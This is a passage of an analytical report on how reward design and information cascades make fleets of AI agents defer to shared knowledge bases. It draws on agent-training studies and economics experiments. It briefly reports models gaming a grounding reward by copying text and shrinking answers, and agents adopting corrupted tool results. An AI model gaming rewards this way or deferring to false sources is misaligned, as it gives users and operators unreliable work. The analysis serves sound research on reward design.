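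EchoSpec's own training method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which a larger model, with hints, searches past the copies to the original page. The second is reinforcement learning on the altered corpora. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent found the original page and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining earns 1 when the answer is missing and 0 when it is available, and a wrong answer costs λ. An agent that has found the page, and whose answer is right with probability *p*, expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering and nothing from abstaining. It should therefore answer only if

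*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Yang and colleagues used 0.1, so their reward still favored a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

A larger penalty could give the maintenance agents a reason to check. Suppose each agent can pass its case to a technician and earn nothing, and the penalty for a wrong repair is λ = 5, so it should attempt a repair only when it is more than 83% sure. Copying the entry without inspecting the machine earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 on average. Inspecting once, and handing over the case if the result contradicts the entry, earns 0.48. One observation now changes what the agent does, so inspecting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the reward by less than 0.08. However, technicians would have to deal with about 68 of the 200 machines.

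EchoSpec also gave agents a bonus for finding the original page, whatever they then answered and even if they abstained. This rewards agents for looking without changing the threshold for answering. An operator could reward inspections in the same way.

With the full method, deference to eight false copies fell from 59% to 29% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy in those conditions rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. Most of the improvement in deference came from the examples and from practice on the altered corpora. Training with the penalty but without the examples left deference at 69%. The full method without the penalty brought deference to 29%, but reduced abstention on deleted pages from 38% to 21%. The bonus made little difference when the larger model supplied the examples, but it lowered deference from 56% to 51.5% when the smaller model generated its own. Deference rose from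 19% to 39% when the false pages were written by a language model that had played no part in the training.

A reward's effect also depends on the training algorithm. A common method called GRPO scores several attempts at one task, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Yang and colleagues prove that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels λ, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a huge one. By the same algebra, if attempts differ only in whether they follow the entry, GRPO would cancel any agreement weight below 0.5, and a weight above 0.5 would teach agents to follow the entry every time. Other parts of a real reward would make the cancellation incomplete, but an operator still can't assume that halving *w* will halve its effect.

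These experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. Size made little difference within that range, since the 32-billion-parameter model deferred 63% of the time and the 7-billion one 61%. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that larger models would do better. It tested agents that were given a neural network for classifying items in a graph, and found that the stronger the language model, the more completely it adopted the network's output. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) fed corrupted tool results to 14 models. The models adopted the false web-search results 68% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer in their reasoning.

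EchoSpec also tested repeated pages with no stated authority. A shared knowledge base might instead have one entry on the question, and the agent's instructions might call it official. That could lead the agent to defer more strongly, and make deferring justified more often.

### Rewards for staying within the supplied text

Rewarding correctness alone can make a model's reasoning less grounded. When *GRACE* (2026) trained a small model only on getting answers right, its accuracy rose, but the share of its reasoning steps faithful to the supplied text fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) made search agents more faithful at about the same accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks. Models can also depart from a source because they disagree with it. In one comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*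 (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters was faithful to 97% of sources with confirming claims and 66% of those with opposing claims.

Tests of this kind mostly use documents that contain the right answer, so they show little about what the same rewards do when a document is wrong. Some training even rewards models for repeating a document's false claims. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 synthetic questions, some with passages that contradict a known fact. The reward counted the passage's false answer as correct. This teaches a model to follow a document over its own memory, which is useful when the document is newer than the model. But the model has no observations of its own, so the training can't teach it when to trust an observation over a document.

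The agreement weight, *w*, can sometimes be worked out from a published reward. Rentschler and Roberts scored answers with three questions, two about whether the answer came from the supplied context and one about whether it matched the correct answer. If the three count equally, *w* is two thirds, and an agent would earn more by deferring to the knowledge base however much contrary evidence it had. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) gave correctness twice the weight of faithfulness when training a model to judge answers. That makes *w* one third, and a maintenance agent rewarded with that weight would need four net contrary observations to override the knowledge base.

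A reward can also give credit for accuracy only when the answer is supported, as in *MedAgent-R1*. The effect depends on what an agent may cite. If only the knowledge base counts, overriding the entry earns nothing for accuracy, just as if *w* were above 0.5. If the agent may also cite its own gauge reading, a well-supported override can earn the full reward. An operator can therefore keep a grounding reward and remove much of its bias by letting logged observations count as support.

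Grounding rewards can also encourage plain copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to maximize the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The reward rose from 87% to 99%, but the model got there by writing less and copying more:

| Training | Text copied from the passages | Average length in words | Questions declined | Correct short answers included |
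|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| Grounding reward | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 39% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
| With a penalty for copying | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

Each penalty fixed one problem and made another worse. Pham and colleagues had more success by scoring each sentence separately and giving credit only if the model wrote it itself, the passages supported it and it added information beyond the question. In the median case, this cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. A fleet with a simple grounding reward could likewise fill its reports with sentences copied from the runbook and leave out what the agents saw.

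Checking that a citation supports a claim also doesn't show whether several citations are independent. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a check on the final answer. A third of them cited several web addresses that traced back to one original source. The researchers trained a reward model to check whether sources are independent and whether the answer deals with conflicts between them. Using it as the only reward raised the share of answers in the top three of seven grades from 19% to 40%. The reward model grades how an answer uses evidence, not whether the answer is correct, so an operator would still need a separate reward for correctness. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *CTRL-RAG* that a model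 that judges its own grounding without objective feedback can accumulate errors until training collapses.

Rewarding abstention also involves a trade-off. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with separate levels for correct, declined and wrong answers, which reduced wrong answers but did not increase right ones. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models the same questions with and without the necessary information in the context. Most models were far more likely to answer when they should have abstained than to abstain when they should have answered. Training on more answerable questions made this worse, while training on more unanswerable ones led models to abstain even when the context contained the answer.

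Training against deference can go too far in the same way. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only on misleading context may learn to distrust all context, and adds matched examples in which the context is correct or irrelevant. For the maintenance fleet, that would mean training on both cases where the entry is wrong and the inspection right, and cases where the inspection is misleading. Agents will also learn to override the entry too readily if it is wrong in half the training conflicts but in only a fifth of real ones.

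## Tracing how cascades form when actions feed the knowledge base

A reward with no agreement weight leads each agent to act well on what it knows, but it doesn't make the agents' actions informative to one another. This becomes a problem with write-back, because later agents read earlier agents' repairs. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them, one after another. Everyone knows that A is better with probability 51%, and each person also has one private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, sees that it cancels her own, and goes to A because of the 51% probability. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice.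 All hundred end up at A, although the tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

### The first few agents

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this goes wrong. To apply its model to the maintenance fleet, suppose the knowledge base has no entry for a new fault, and the two repairs are equally likely to be right. The 200 agents reach their machines one at a time. Each makes one observation, which is right 70% of the time, and reads a log that shows which repairs earlier agents carried out but not what they observed. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

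The first agent follows its own observation. The second agent can tell from the log what the first saw. If its observation agrees, it carries out the same repair. If not, the two observations cancel and it tosses a coin.

| What the first two agents observe | Probability | Both repairs right | Both repairs wrong | Repairs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both observations right | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
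| One right, one wrong | 0.42 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| Both observations wrong | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

Suppose the third agent finds two identical repairs in the log. Such a pair is about 3.05 times as likely (0.595/0.195) if the repair is right as if it is wrong. A contrary observation of its own shifts the odds back by a factor of only 2.33, so the agent carries out the same repair whatever it observes. This is an information cascade. The fourth agent knows that the third would have made the same repair regardless, so it learns nothing from the third repair and is in the same position, as is every later agent.

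If the first two repairs differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun is 4% after four agents and 0.04% after ten. Eventually, 75.3% of sequences settle on the right repair (0.595/0.79) and 24.7% on the wrong one. On average, only about two and a half agents act on their own evidence before a cascade starts, and the other agents' observations are lost. The fleet makes about 50 wrong repairs on average, compared with 60 if every agent ignored the log. The order of the observations can matter more than their number, because two misleading ones at the start outweigh any number of good ones later.

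How often the fleet settles on the wrong answer depends heavily on what agents do when their evidence is balanced. In the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that such agents follow their own observation. The second repair then always reveals what the second agent saw, and by their formula only 15.5% of sequences settle on the wrong answer. But if agents earn any reward for matching the logged repair, the second agent copies the first instead of tossing a coin, and so does every agent after it. The whole fleet is then wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single agent.

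Charging for inspections also leads to 30%. Even with its own observation, the second agent can do no better than copy the first, so neither it nor any later agent will pay for one, however small the charge.

### Starting with an entry

Restoring the entry that is right with probability 0.9 starts the cascade at once. The entry outweighs any single observation, so even the first agent follows it whatever it observes. The error rate falls from about 25% to 10%, but it is still 10% for the two-hundredth agent because none of the repairs in between has added any information.

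A weaker entry can do harm. An entry that is right 72% of the time still outweighs one observation, so every agent follows it and the fleet is wrong 28% of the time, compared with about 25% if there were no entry. Any entry that is right between 70% and about 75% of the time has this effect, and the range extends to about 84% if agents follow their own observations when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that releasing information before anyone has acted can leave some people worse off, and gave early, sketchy reports about the benefits of oat bran as a possible case. An operator might therefore do better to leave a new fault without an entry than to publish the first plausible guess as official.

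A cascade can also start when the agent that acts first is slightly better than the rest. If the first agent's observation is right 72% of the time and everyone else's 70%, all the others copy it. The survey notes that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. In a mixed fleet, the agents with the best sensors or the strongest model would also be more useful later in the sequence, where they could correct a wrong cascade instead of starting one.

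### Why 200 compliant repairs confirm nothing

Suppose the operator looks at the log after all 200 agents have followed the entry. The log adds no evidence that the entry is right, even though it shows 200 agents on 200 machines choosing the same repair. Agents that always defer would have produced this log with probability 1 whether the entry was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the entry is still 90% likely to be right.

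Someone who mistook each of ten repairs for an agreeing observation would put the odds in the entry's favor at 9 × (7/3)¹⁰, or about 43,000 to 1, when the true odds are 9 to 1.

Usage figures, such as those in Tencent's console, have the same weakness. If a fleet of agents defers to the knowledge base, a wrong entry would have a high usage count, so a rule that deletes only unused entries would never remove it.

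A log of outcomes is much more useful. Only one of the two repairs fixes the fault, so a single reliable record of whether a machine recovered would show which one works. A cascade is a danger when results arrive late or nobody links them to the repair. Even immediate results may not prevent one if more than one action works. The survey describes a case in which one option is worth either 1 or −1, and another either 2 or −2. If early results for the first option are good, people can settle on it and never find out that the second is worth twice as much. Similarly, a fleet could settle on a restart that clears an alarm and never try the repair that would stop the alarm from coming back.

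### How little it takes to break a cascade

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little more can end it. In the case with no entry, two identical repairs started the cascade, and the odds have stayed at 3.05 to 1. Suppose the operator then publishes the result of one independent test, and it contradicts the fleet's choice. If the test is right more than about 57% of the time, it lowers the odds enough that the next agent will act on its own observation. This is true however many agents have joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this fragility. They contrast it with conformity that rests on punishment or on a wish to fit in, which grows stronger as more people join.

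The 90% entry is only slightly harder to overturn. Two published observations against it lower its odds to 1.65 to 1, and the next agent that sees contrary evidence will override it. An agreement weight of 0.2 raises the number of published observations needed from two to three. This holds only if the published observations are a fair sample, such as the results of two random inspections, rather than two contrary results picked out of 200.

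Breaking a cascade doesn't guarantee the next one will be right, but repeated tests quickly improve the chances. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the odds for a line of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. With no public information, 81% of lines end in the correct cascade. Publishing an average of one extra signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%.

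### Recording what agents saw

Recording every observation works better still. Until a cascade would have begun, agents act exactly as they would if they saw only repairs. After that point, the recorded observations keep accumulating even if the agents are still following the entry. If every agent reads all the earlier observations and combines them with the entry by the log-odds rule, the 200 agents do far better:

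| What later agents can read | Average wrong repairs, out of 200 | If the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier repairs, no entry | About 50 | Does not apply |
| The entry and earlier repairs | 20 | All 200 wrong |
| The entry and earlier observations | About 1 | About 8 wrong before the fleet settles on the right repair |

This works only if the agents read enough of the record. An agent that reads only its own observation and the latest recorded one has at most two against the entry, and it takes three to justify an override. The fleet would keep following a wrong entry forever, even with all the evidence in the log. A search tool that returns only the top few results could cause this by accident.

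A finer choice of actions can also reveal what agents saw. If an agent picks a number and its reward depends on how close it gets, even weak evidence shifts the number a little, so a reader can infer the evidence from the shift. A maintenance agent that records its confidence in the entry as 79% or 95% has in effect reported its observation. A form that offers only "likely" and "unlikely" would get "likely" in both cases. More options don't always help, though, and according to the survey, adding an attractive compromise can make agents settle sooner. Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options and still produces herds, because only the exact answer is rewarded and a small shift towards one's own evidence gains nothing.

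### Occasional decisive evidence

The maintenance agents' observations are all equally weak, so no single one can outweigh the entry. Economists call such evidence *bounded* because there is a limit to how sure a single signal can make anyone. Evidence is *unbounded* if some signals, however rare, are strong enough to overcome any degree of confidence in the opposite view. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) showed that a long line of rational agents can stay wrong when evidence is bounded. When it is unbounded, some agent eventually gets a signal strong enough to break a wrong herd, and everyone ends up acting correctly.

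Suppose that one machine in 50 shows damage that reveals the right repair beyond doubt, and that agents otherwise defer. If the entry is wrong, the agent that gets the first such machine overrides it, and later agents follow the override because they know that only decisive evidence could have caused it. On average, about 48 agents carry out the wrong repair instead of 200. There is a 1.8% chance that no machine in the fleet shows the damage.

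This also makes compliance evidence that the entry is right. If the entry were wrong, 200 repairs without an override would be very unlikely, so a log of 200 compliant repairs would now raise the odds in the entry's favor from 9:1 to about 510:1. This holds only if agents are free to act on what they find. An agreement weight above 0.5 removes that freedom, so compliance is again not evidence about the entry.

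An operator can't easily tell which case applies. According to the survey, no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from none at all. Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail in a different way when agents have different preferences. Beliefs can settle at a point where no agent can draw a decisive lesson from the record, and each type of agent keeps splitting between the two actions. If some agents in a fleet prioritize speed and others prioritize avoiding damage, their log could be hard to learn from for this reason.

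### Learning that continues but slows down

Economists disagree about how much weight to give permanent mistakes. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, argues that incorrect herds are not a robust result, because they disappear when actions are continuous or signals are unbounded. He argues that learning from others is still slow in almost every version of the model.

In his own model, people try to predict an unknown quantity, and each sees a noisy record of earlier predictions. As the public record improves, people sensibly give it more weight and their private signals less. Their predictions then contain less new information, and the noise in the record hides more of it. Suppose one agent acts at a time, the knowledge base starts out worth 2.6 observations, and the noise in the record is as large as the noise in an observation. When the record is worth τ observations, the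 next logged prediction adds only

1 / (1 + (1 + τ)²)

of an observation. The first adds 0.07. It takes about 66 agents to double the value of the knowledge base and about 420 more to double it again. If agents logged their observations exactly, the first doubling would take three agents. Over long periods the formula makes the value of the record grow with the cube root of the number of agents, so each doubling takes about eight times as many agents in total. Summaries that paraphrase or round off what agents did would add noise of this kind.

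When people have only two actions to choose from, they can learn slowly even if evidence is unbounded. Vives cites a result by Chamley that the shared belief then approaches the truth no faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of people who have acted. If people shared their signals, the belief would approach the truth exponentially fast. For a fleet of 200, a mistake that takes 10,000 repairs to correct is as bad as a permanent one.

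These models have each agent act once, but many software agents work on the same problem repeatedly while watching each other. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies this case. In every round, each member of a group gets a new private signal, acts, and then sees what everyone else did. Everyone learns the truth eventually, but how quickly the error rate falls depends on what the agents can see. If *n* agents share their signals, it falls *n* times as fast as for one agent alone. If they see only each other's actions, and the signals follow a normal distribution, it falls at most four times as fast, however large the group. In the long run, then, 200 agents watching each other's actions learn more slowly than four that share their signals, and at least 98% of their evidence is wasted.

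The cause is an early consensus. Each agent reasons that if the consensus were wrong, someone would probably have seen enough evidence to break it by now. Every round without dissent makes the consensus look more reliable, so agents need increasingly strong evidence to break it. If the consensus is wrong, their own signals meanwhile point more and more the other way. Harel and colleagues prove that when a group has been unanimously wrong for a long time, it is very likely that every member's private evidence strongly favors the right answer.

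The simulations held the group's total evidence per round constant, so members of larger groups had weaker signals. By the tenth round, agents in groups of 40 and 100 were wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 0.07% for agents that shared their signals.

The maintenance example is less severe because each observation is fairly strong evidence. Suppose each agent inspects its own machine once a round, the observations are independent, and everyone sees any override. If the entry is wrong, about 69 agents will have three contrary observations by the third round and will override it. If it is right, only about five will. Anyone who counts the overrides would therefore know by the fourth round whether the entry is right. Groupthink is a greater danger when each agent's evidence is weak, or when agents have stopped inspecting because it lowers their reward.

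Harel and colleagues also found that the problem doesn't arise when one agent sees everyone's actions and the others see only their own signals. That agent's speed of learning rises in proportion to the size of the group, because the others aren't copying anyone and so their actions stay informative.

### Where software agents fit the model

Vives doubted that the basic model closely fits any of the human situations people had applied it to, from choosing a restaurant to having children. Agent fleets fit some of the model's assumptions better than people do, but violate others.

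In the model, agents act one at a time in a known order, but fleets often act in batches. Batching helps when the knowledge base has no entry yet. If nine agents finish before the log first updates, their majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a cascade that starts from single repairs. Delaying write-back therefore preserves some independence, but it doesn't help if all the agents have already read the same entry.

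Because software can log every action, agents in some fleets can see more of what others have done than people in any crowd can. But while a store of procedures can easily count how often agents run each one, it may have no record of agents that considered a procedure and rejected it. The survey describes a model in which people see only how many others adopted something, and don't know how many people decided before them. In this model, a large population will almost certainly cascade towards adoption, whether or not adopting is right.

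The assumption that agents are rational is probably the least realistic. A rational agent knows that most of the repairs in a log are copies. An agent with no entry to go on that mistakes ten identical repairs for ten independent findings will put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. It acts as a rational agent would, but changing its mind now takes about ten contrary findings instead of one, so the cascade is no longer fragile. The survey reports that agents who badly underestimate how much others have copied can become certain of the wrong answer. *EchoSpec*'s results with repeated false pages give some reason to expect this from language models. Experiments on write-back in agent memory test the effect more directly.

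Overconfidence, though irrational, can also help. Agents that overrate their own observations keep acting on them when they should defer, and later agents can learn from those actions. Conflict reports would provide the same information with far fewer mistaken actions.

The models also assume that people choose actions for their own benefit, with no interest in informing those who come later, and that nobody can see their reasons. The operator of a fleet of agents can change both conditions by requiring an observation field in every log entry and rewarding agents for filling it in accurately.

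## What experiments with people show about paying for agreement

The cascade models assume that people weigh evidence correctly and care only about being right. Since the 1990s, economists have put people in the situation these models describe, with real money at stake, and some have changed the payments to see how people behave when they are paid for agreeing.

### The urn game

Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first of these experiments in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. A die roll picked one of two urns. One held two light balls and a dark one, and the other held two dark balls and a light one. Six people took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Later players heard the earlier guesses but did not see the balls drawn. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one earned nothing, whatever the others guessed.

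Each player's ball indicates the right urn two times in three. If the first two players name the same urn, and each went by their own ball, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. If the third player's ball indicates the other urn, the odds still favor the first urn by 2 to 1, so the third player should name it too, and so should everyone after. In the basic version of the game, the early guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Nobody paid these players to agree, so removing the agreement weight from a reward won't prevent cascades by itself.

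Anderson and Holt's players guessed against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it, according to *Self-correcting Information Cascades* by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues. In *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) ran a larger version of the experiment over the internet with more than 6,000 people, usually in groups of 20. These players fitted the theory less well than those in earlier studies, which Drehmann and colleagues attribute to longer sequences and to one option being more likely from the start.

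### Changing what earns money

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, come closest to testing a deference incentive. They kept the private signals and public guesses, and compared three payment rules:

| What earned money | Best guess for a player whose signal contradicts the first two guesses | What Hung and Plott found |
|---|---|---|
| Being right | The others' answer | Cascades, as in Anderson and Holt's game |
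| The majority being right | Her own signal | Far fewer cascades |
| Matching the majority, with a smaller payment for being right | The others' answer, if she expects later players to follow it too | Substantial cascades |

Paying players for the majority's accuracy works because a single guess changes the majority only if all the other guesses split evenly. If the others are also going by their own signals, their evidence cancels out in an even split, leaving a player only her own signal to go on. She should therefore announce it even after a run of guesses the other way.

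That argument assumes that both answers start out equally likely, so it needs adjusting for a fleet with a shared knowledge base. If every agent has read an entry that is right 90% of the time, the entry's answer is still much more likely to be correct when observations are evenly split, and an agent paid for the majority's accuracy would do better to vote with the entry. As with conflict reports, the operator can avoid this by collecting observations instead of conclusions.

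The incentive to report honestly also weakens as the group grows. Suppose there is no entry and each observation is right 70% of the time. In a group of nine, the other eight split evenly about 14% of the time, so an agent that misreported its observation would lose about 6% of its expected reward. In a group of 201, an even split happens between one and two times in a billion. People can understand that the group depends on everyone reporting honestly, but reinforcement learning responds only to differences in reward, and in the larger group there would be practically no difference. An operator who wants to train agents this way should score them in small groups.

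The conformity payment is like an agreement weight above 0.5, since matching earned more than being right. Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings in which people have a reason to make their reports conform to others'. They found substantial cascades under this rule, but cascades were already common when players earned money only for being right, so the finding is weaker evidence than it looks. The contrast with the majority rule is sharper. In theory, though, conformity pay makes groups wrong more often. If it leads everyone to copy the first player, a group using Anderson and Holt's urns will be wrong a third of the time. If players earn money only for being right and go by their own ball when the evidence is balanced, a long sequence settles on the wrong urn a fifth of the time.

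Hung and Plott's players also had to match a majority that hadn't formed yet. The first player had no earlier choice to copy, so the group saw at least one choice based on a private signal. An agent rewarded for matching a written entry knows what to match before it starts, so even the first observation can be lost.

### How small payments for matching add up

In one of Drehmann and colleagues' games, a correct choice between two investments earned 10 points, and each player also earned 0.4 points for every other group member who made the same choice. With 19 other players, this bonus could reach 7.6 points.

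Investment A was the right one 55% of the time, and each player had a tip that was right 60% of the time. If a player's tip favors B, then B is 55% likely to be right, so choosing it raises her expected earnings from the investment by about 1 point. But she also loses 7.6 points if everyone else is choosing A. Drehmann and colleagues show that in one possible equilibrium, everyone ignores their tips and chooses A. In others, everyone copies the first player or everyone does the opposite.

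The effect is stronger in a fleet of 200. Suppose an agent gets a bonus worth half a percent of the reward for a correct repair for each other agent that does the same thing. Once the rest of the fleet is following the entry, the bonuses add up to about as much as the reward for the repair itself, which is equivalent to an agreement weight of about 0.5. A developer who scores agents by how consistent they are with one another could create such a reward without mentioning the knowledge base.

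In these games people looked mostly at the choices already made and ignored how their own choice would affect later players. In another version, players could see how much each predecessor had earned in earlier, unrelated rounds. A rational player would have ignored this, but people tended to follow the predecessor who had earned the most. Those predecessors did choose correctly more often on average, so the habit wasn't foolish, but it means that a label such as "most successful agent" can attract more deference than the evidence behind it justifies.

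Payments for matching can also keep a group on a choice that everyone knows is out of date. In *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), people played a game in which their preferences changed over time while they remained under pressure to act like the majority. Groups kept their old behavior even when it was common knowledge that almost nobody wanted it any longer. Likewise, every agent in a fleet could have evidence that a repair procedure is obsolete and still keep using it, because the first to stop would lose its matching reward.

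Penalties and bonuses may also affect conformity differently. In *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) show in a theoretical model that the possibility of punishment by others gives people a reason to conform, while the possibility of reward gives them a reason to stand out. T-Tech's rule factor acts as a punishment because it can only reduce the reward, while a bonus for a useful conflict report would act as a reward.

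### Why laboratory cascades keep breaking

A cascade has little time to fail in a game with six players. Goeree and colleagues ran the urn game with 20 or 40 players in a row and with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. A cascade began in all 322 sequences but lasted to the end in only 25. Usually it eventually collapsed and another formed. When the new cascade favored a different answer, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

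The breaks helped because they weren't random. In 84% of them, the player who broke the cascade had a signal against it. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often. If a player's evidence makes A correct with probability π, she chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she approaches the perfectly rational player of the cascade models. Going against a cascade costs less, on average, for someone whose own signal also contradicts it, so she does it more often. Every choice then carries some information, and in this model beliefs eventually converge on the truth. Goeree and colleagues found that their players also gave too little weight to what the earlier choices had already established, which made the group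 learn somewhat faster.

Suppose, based on the rates in Anderson and Holt's game, that players break a cascade 25% of the time when they draw a ball that contradicts it and 5% of the time when they draw one that agrees. They would then break a correct cascade in about 12% of turns and a wrong one in about 18%. Each break is worth about two-thirds of a ball as evidence against the cascade, and each player who goes along with it is worth about a ninth of a ball in its favor. Compliance by people is therefore weak evidence that they are right, while compliance by agents that always defer is no evidence at all.

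This resistance can increase errors. If the 200 maintenance agents went against their entry at the same rates, about 22 would override a correct entry and about 38 would override a wrong one. An operator could usually tell from the count whether the entry was right. But unless someone acted on the count, the fleet would make 36 wrong repairs on average instead of 20.

### How far people overrate their own evidence

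Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this kind to measure the resistance. He looked at situations in which a player would earn more by following the other players, given how they really behaved, than by following her own signal. Most of the time, players followed their own signal anyway. On average they gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. An earlier version of the paper put their earnings in these situations at 53% of what was possible, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

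In the reward formula, such a player acts as if the agreement weight were −0.5, or as if mistaken deference did twice as much harm as a mistaken override. This changes little with the 90% entry, because the odds are still 3.9 to 1 in its favor after one contrary observation, and she follows it. If the entry is right 80% of the time, one contrary observation leaves odds of 1.7 to 1. A rational agent would still follow the entry, but Weizsäcker's average player would override it. A fleet of such players would make 60 wrong repairs on average instead of 40, but anyone reading its log could easily see which repair most of the observations favored.

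In Anderson and Holt's game, when a third player's ball contradicts two earlier guesses, the odds that those guesses are right would be exactly 2 to 1, the same as the threshold, if earlier players always guessed carefully. They sometimes don't, so the real odds are a little lower, and it isn't surprising that people in that position so often followed their own ball.

The size of the bias is in dispute. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, criticized the way Weizsäcker estimated what each choice was worth. According to the summary of the published comment in FORRT's replication database, they used a better measure and still found that people depart from rational expectations, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had estimated.

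### When people must choose what to look at

In the experiments described so far, every player got a private signal without giving anything up. In *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) made players choose between drawing a ball and seeing the earlier guesses before guessing which urn was in use. An agent with a tight limit on tool calls faces much the same choice between inspecting its machine and reading the shared knowledge base.

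In a group of four, the first three players should each draw a ball, and only the fourth should look at the earlier guesses instead. The third player would find the right urn 67% of the time by following the two earlier guesses, the same as by drawing a ball, because the guesses disagree four times in nine and she would then have to toss a coin. The fourth player does better with the guesses, since the majority of three is right 74% of the time if those players all went by their own balls.

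Most players switched from drawing a ball to seeing the earlier guesses one place too early, when they were third. This made the guesses less useful to the fourth player, who then had three guesses based on only two balls. Players also quite often guessed against the information they had chosen. As a result, even the fourth player would have done better to draw a ball, but most looked at the guesses. Duffy and colleagues conclude that people overlook ties, fail to discount guesses that copy other guesses, and forget that others make mistakes.

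This seems to contradict Weizsäcker, but Duffy and colleagues argue that the usual design produces his result. In a long sequence, following others is nearly always the best choice, so almost any mistake looks like too much trust in one's own signal. In their own game, drawing a ball was the best choice in practice, so mistakes looked like too much trust in others.

Earlier experiments fit this explanation. When Kübler and Weizsäcker showed people earlier choices for free and charged for private signals, people bought too many signals. When Celen and Hyndman gave out the signals for free and charged for a view of others' choices, people bought too many views. In an experiment by Goeree and Yariv, players could see either a private signal or the choices of people who had not seen one. About a third chose to see those choices, even though they carried no information. These players can't have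 simply miscalculated the value of a useful source, so some people probably do imitate as a rule of thumb.

The two sets of findings can also both be true, because people may hold on to evidence they already have and still not bother to gather it in the first place. For a fleet operator, failing to gather evidence is the more serious problem, because an agent can't report what it never observed.

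Duffy and colleagues compared the same people when they went second in a group of four and when they went second in a pair, where nobody came after them. The information available was identical, but people drew a ball more often in the group of four, where later players would see their guess. This seems to conflict with Drehmann and colleagues' finding that players ignored those who came after them. Perhaps people are willing to help their successors when they only have to draw a ball, but struggle when their own payment depends on how several others will react.

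### Paying individuals or the group

In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues tested payment rules on estimates instead of yes-or-no guesses. They put 141 people into 23 groups and asked them to mark places on a map of London, such as the area where most Korean residents live. Everyone answered twice, and in some trials they saw a star at the average of the group's first answers before answering again. Depending on the payment rule, players earned entries in a prize draw when their own final answer was accurate or when the group's average was.

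With individual pay, seeing the star pulled people's answers together and moved the group's average further from the truth. Bazazi and colleagues estimated a probability of over 99% that each effect was real. With group pay, the probabilities were 73% and 69%, which is little evidence of either effect. Paying people for their own accuracy therefore produced more herding than group pay did, in line with Hung and Plott's findings on majority rule. Herding makes sense for the individual, since an average of several guesses is usually better than one's own.

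There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the payment schemes hardly differed when averaged over trials with and without the star, so the case rests on a clear effect under one scheme and an unclear one under the other. Second, convergence alone doesn't explain the larger error. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the star, the group's average would not have changed. People must have moved unevenly, or the star must have stopped them from improving their answers when they reconsidered. Convergence is riskier for a fleet of agents that leans towards a shared entry, because the entry isn't the average of the agents' own estimates and shifts them all in one direction.

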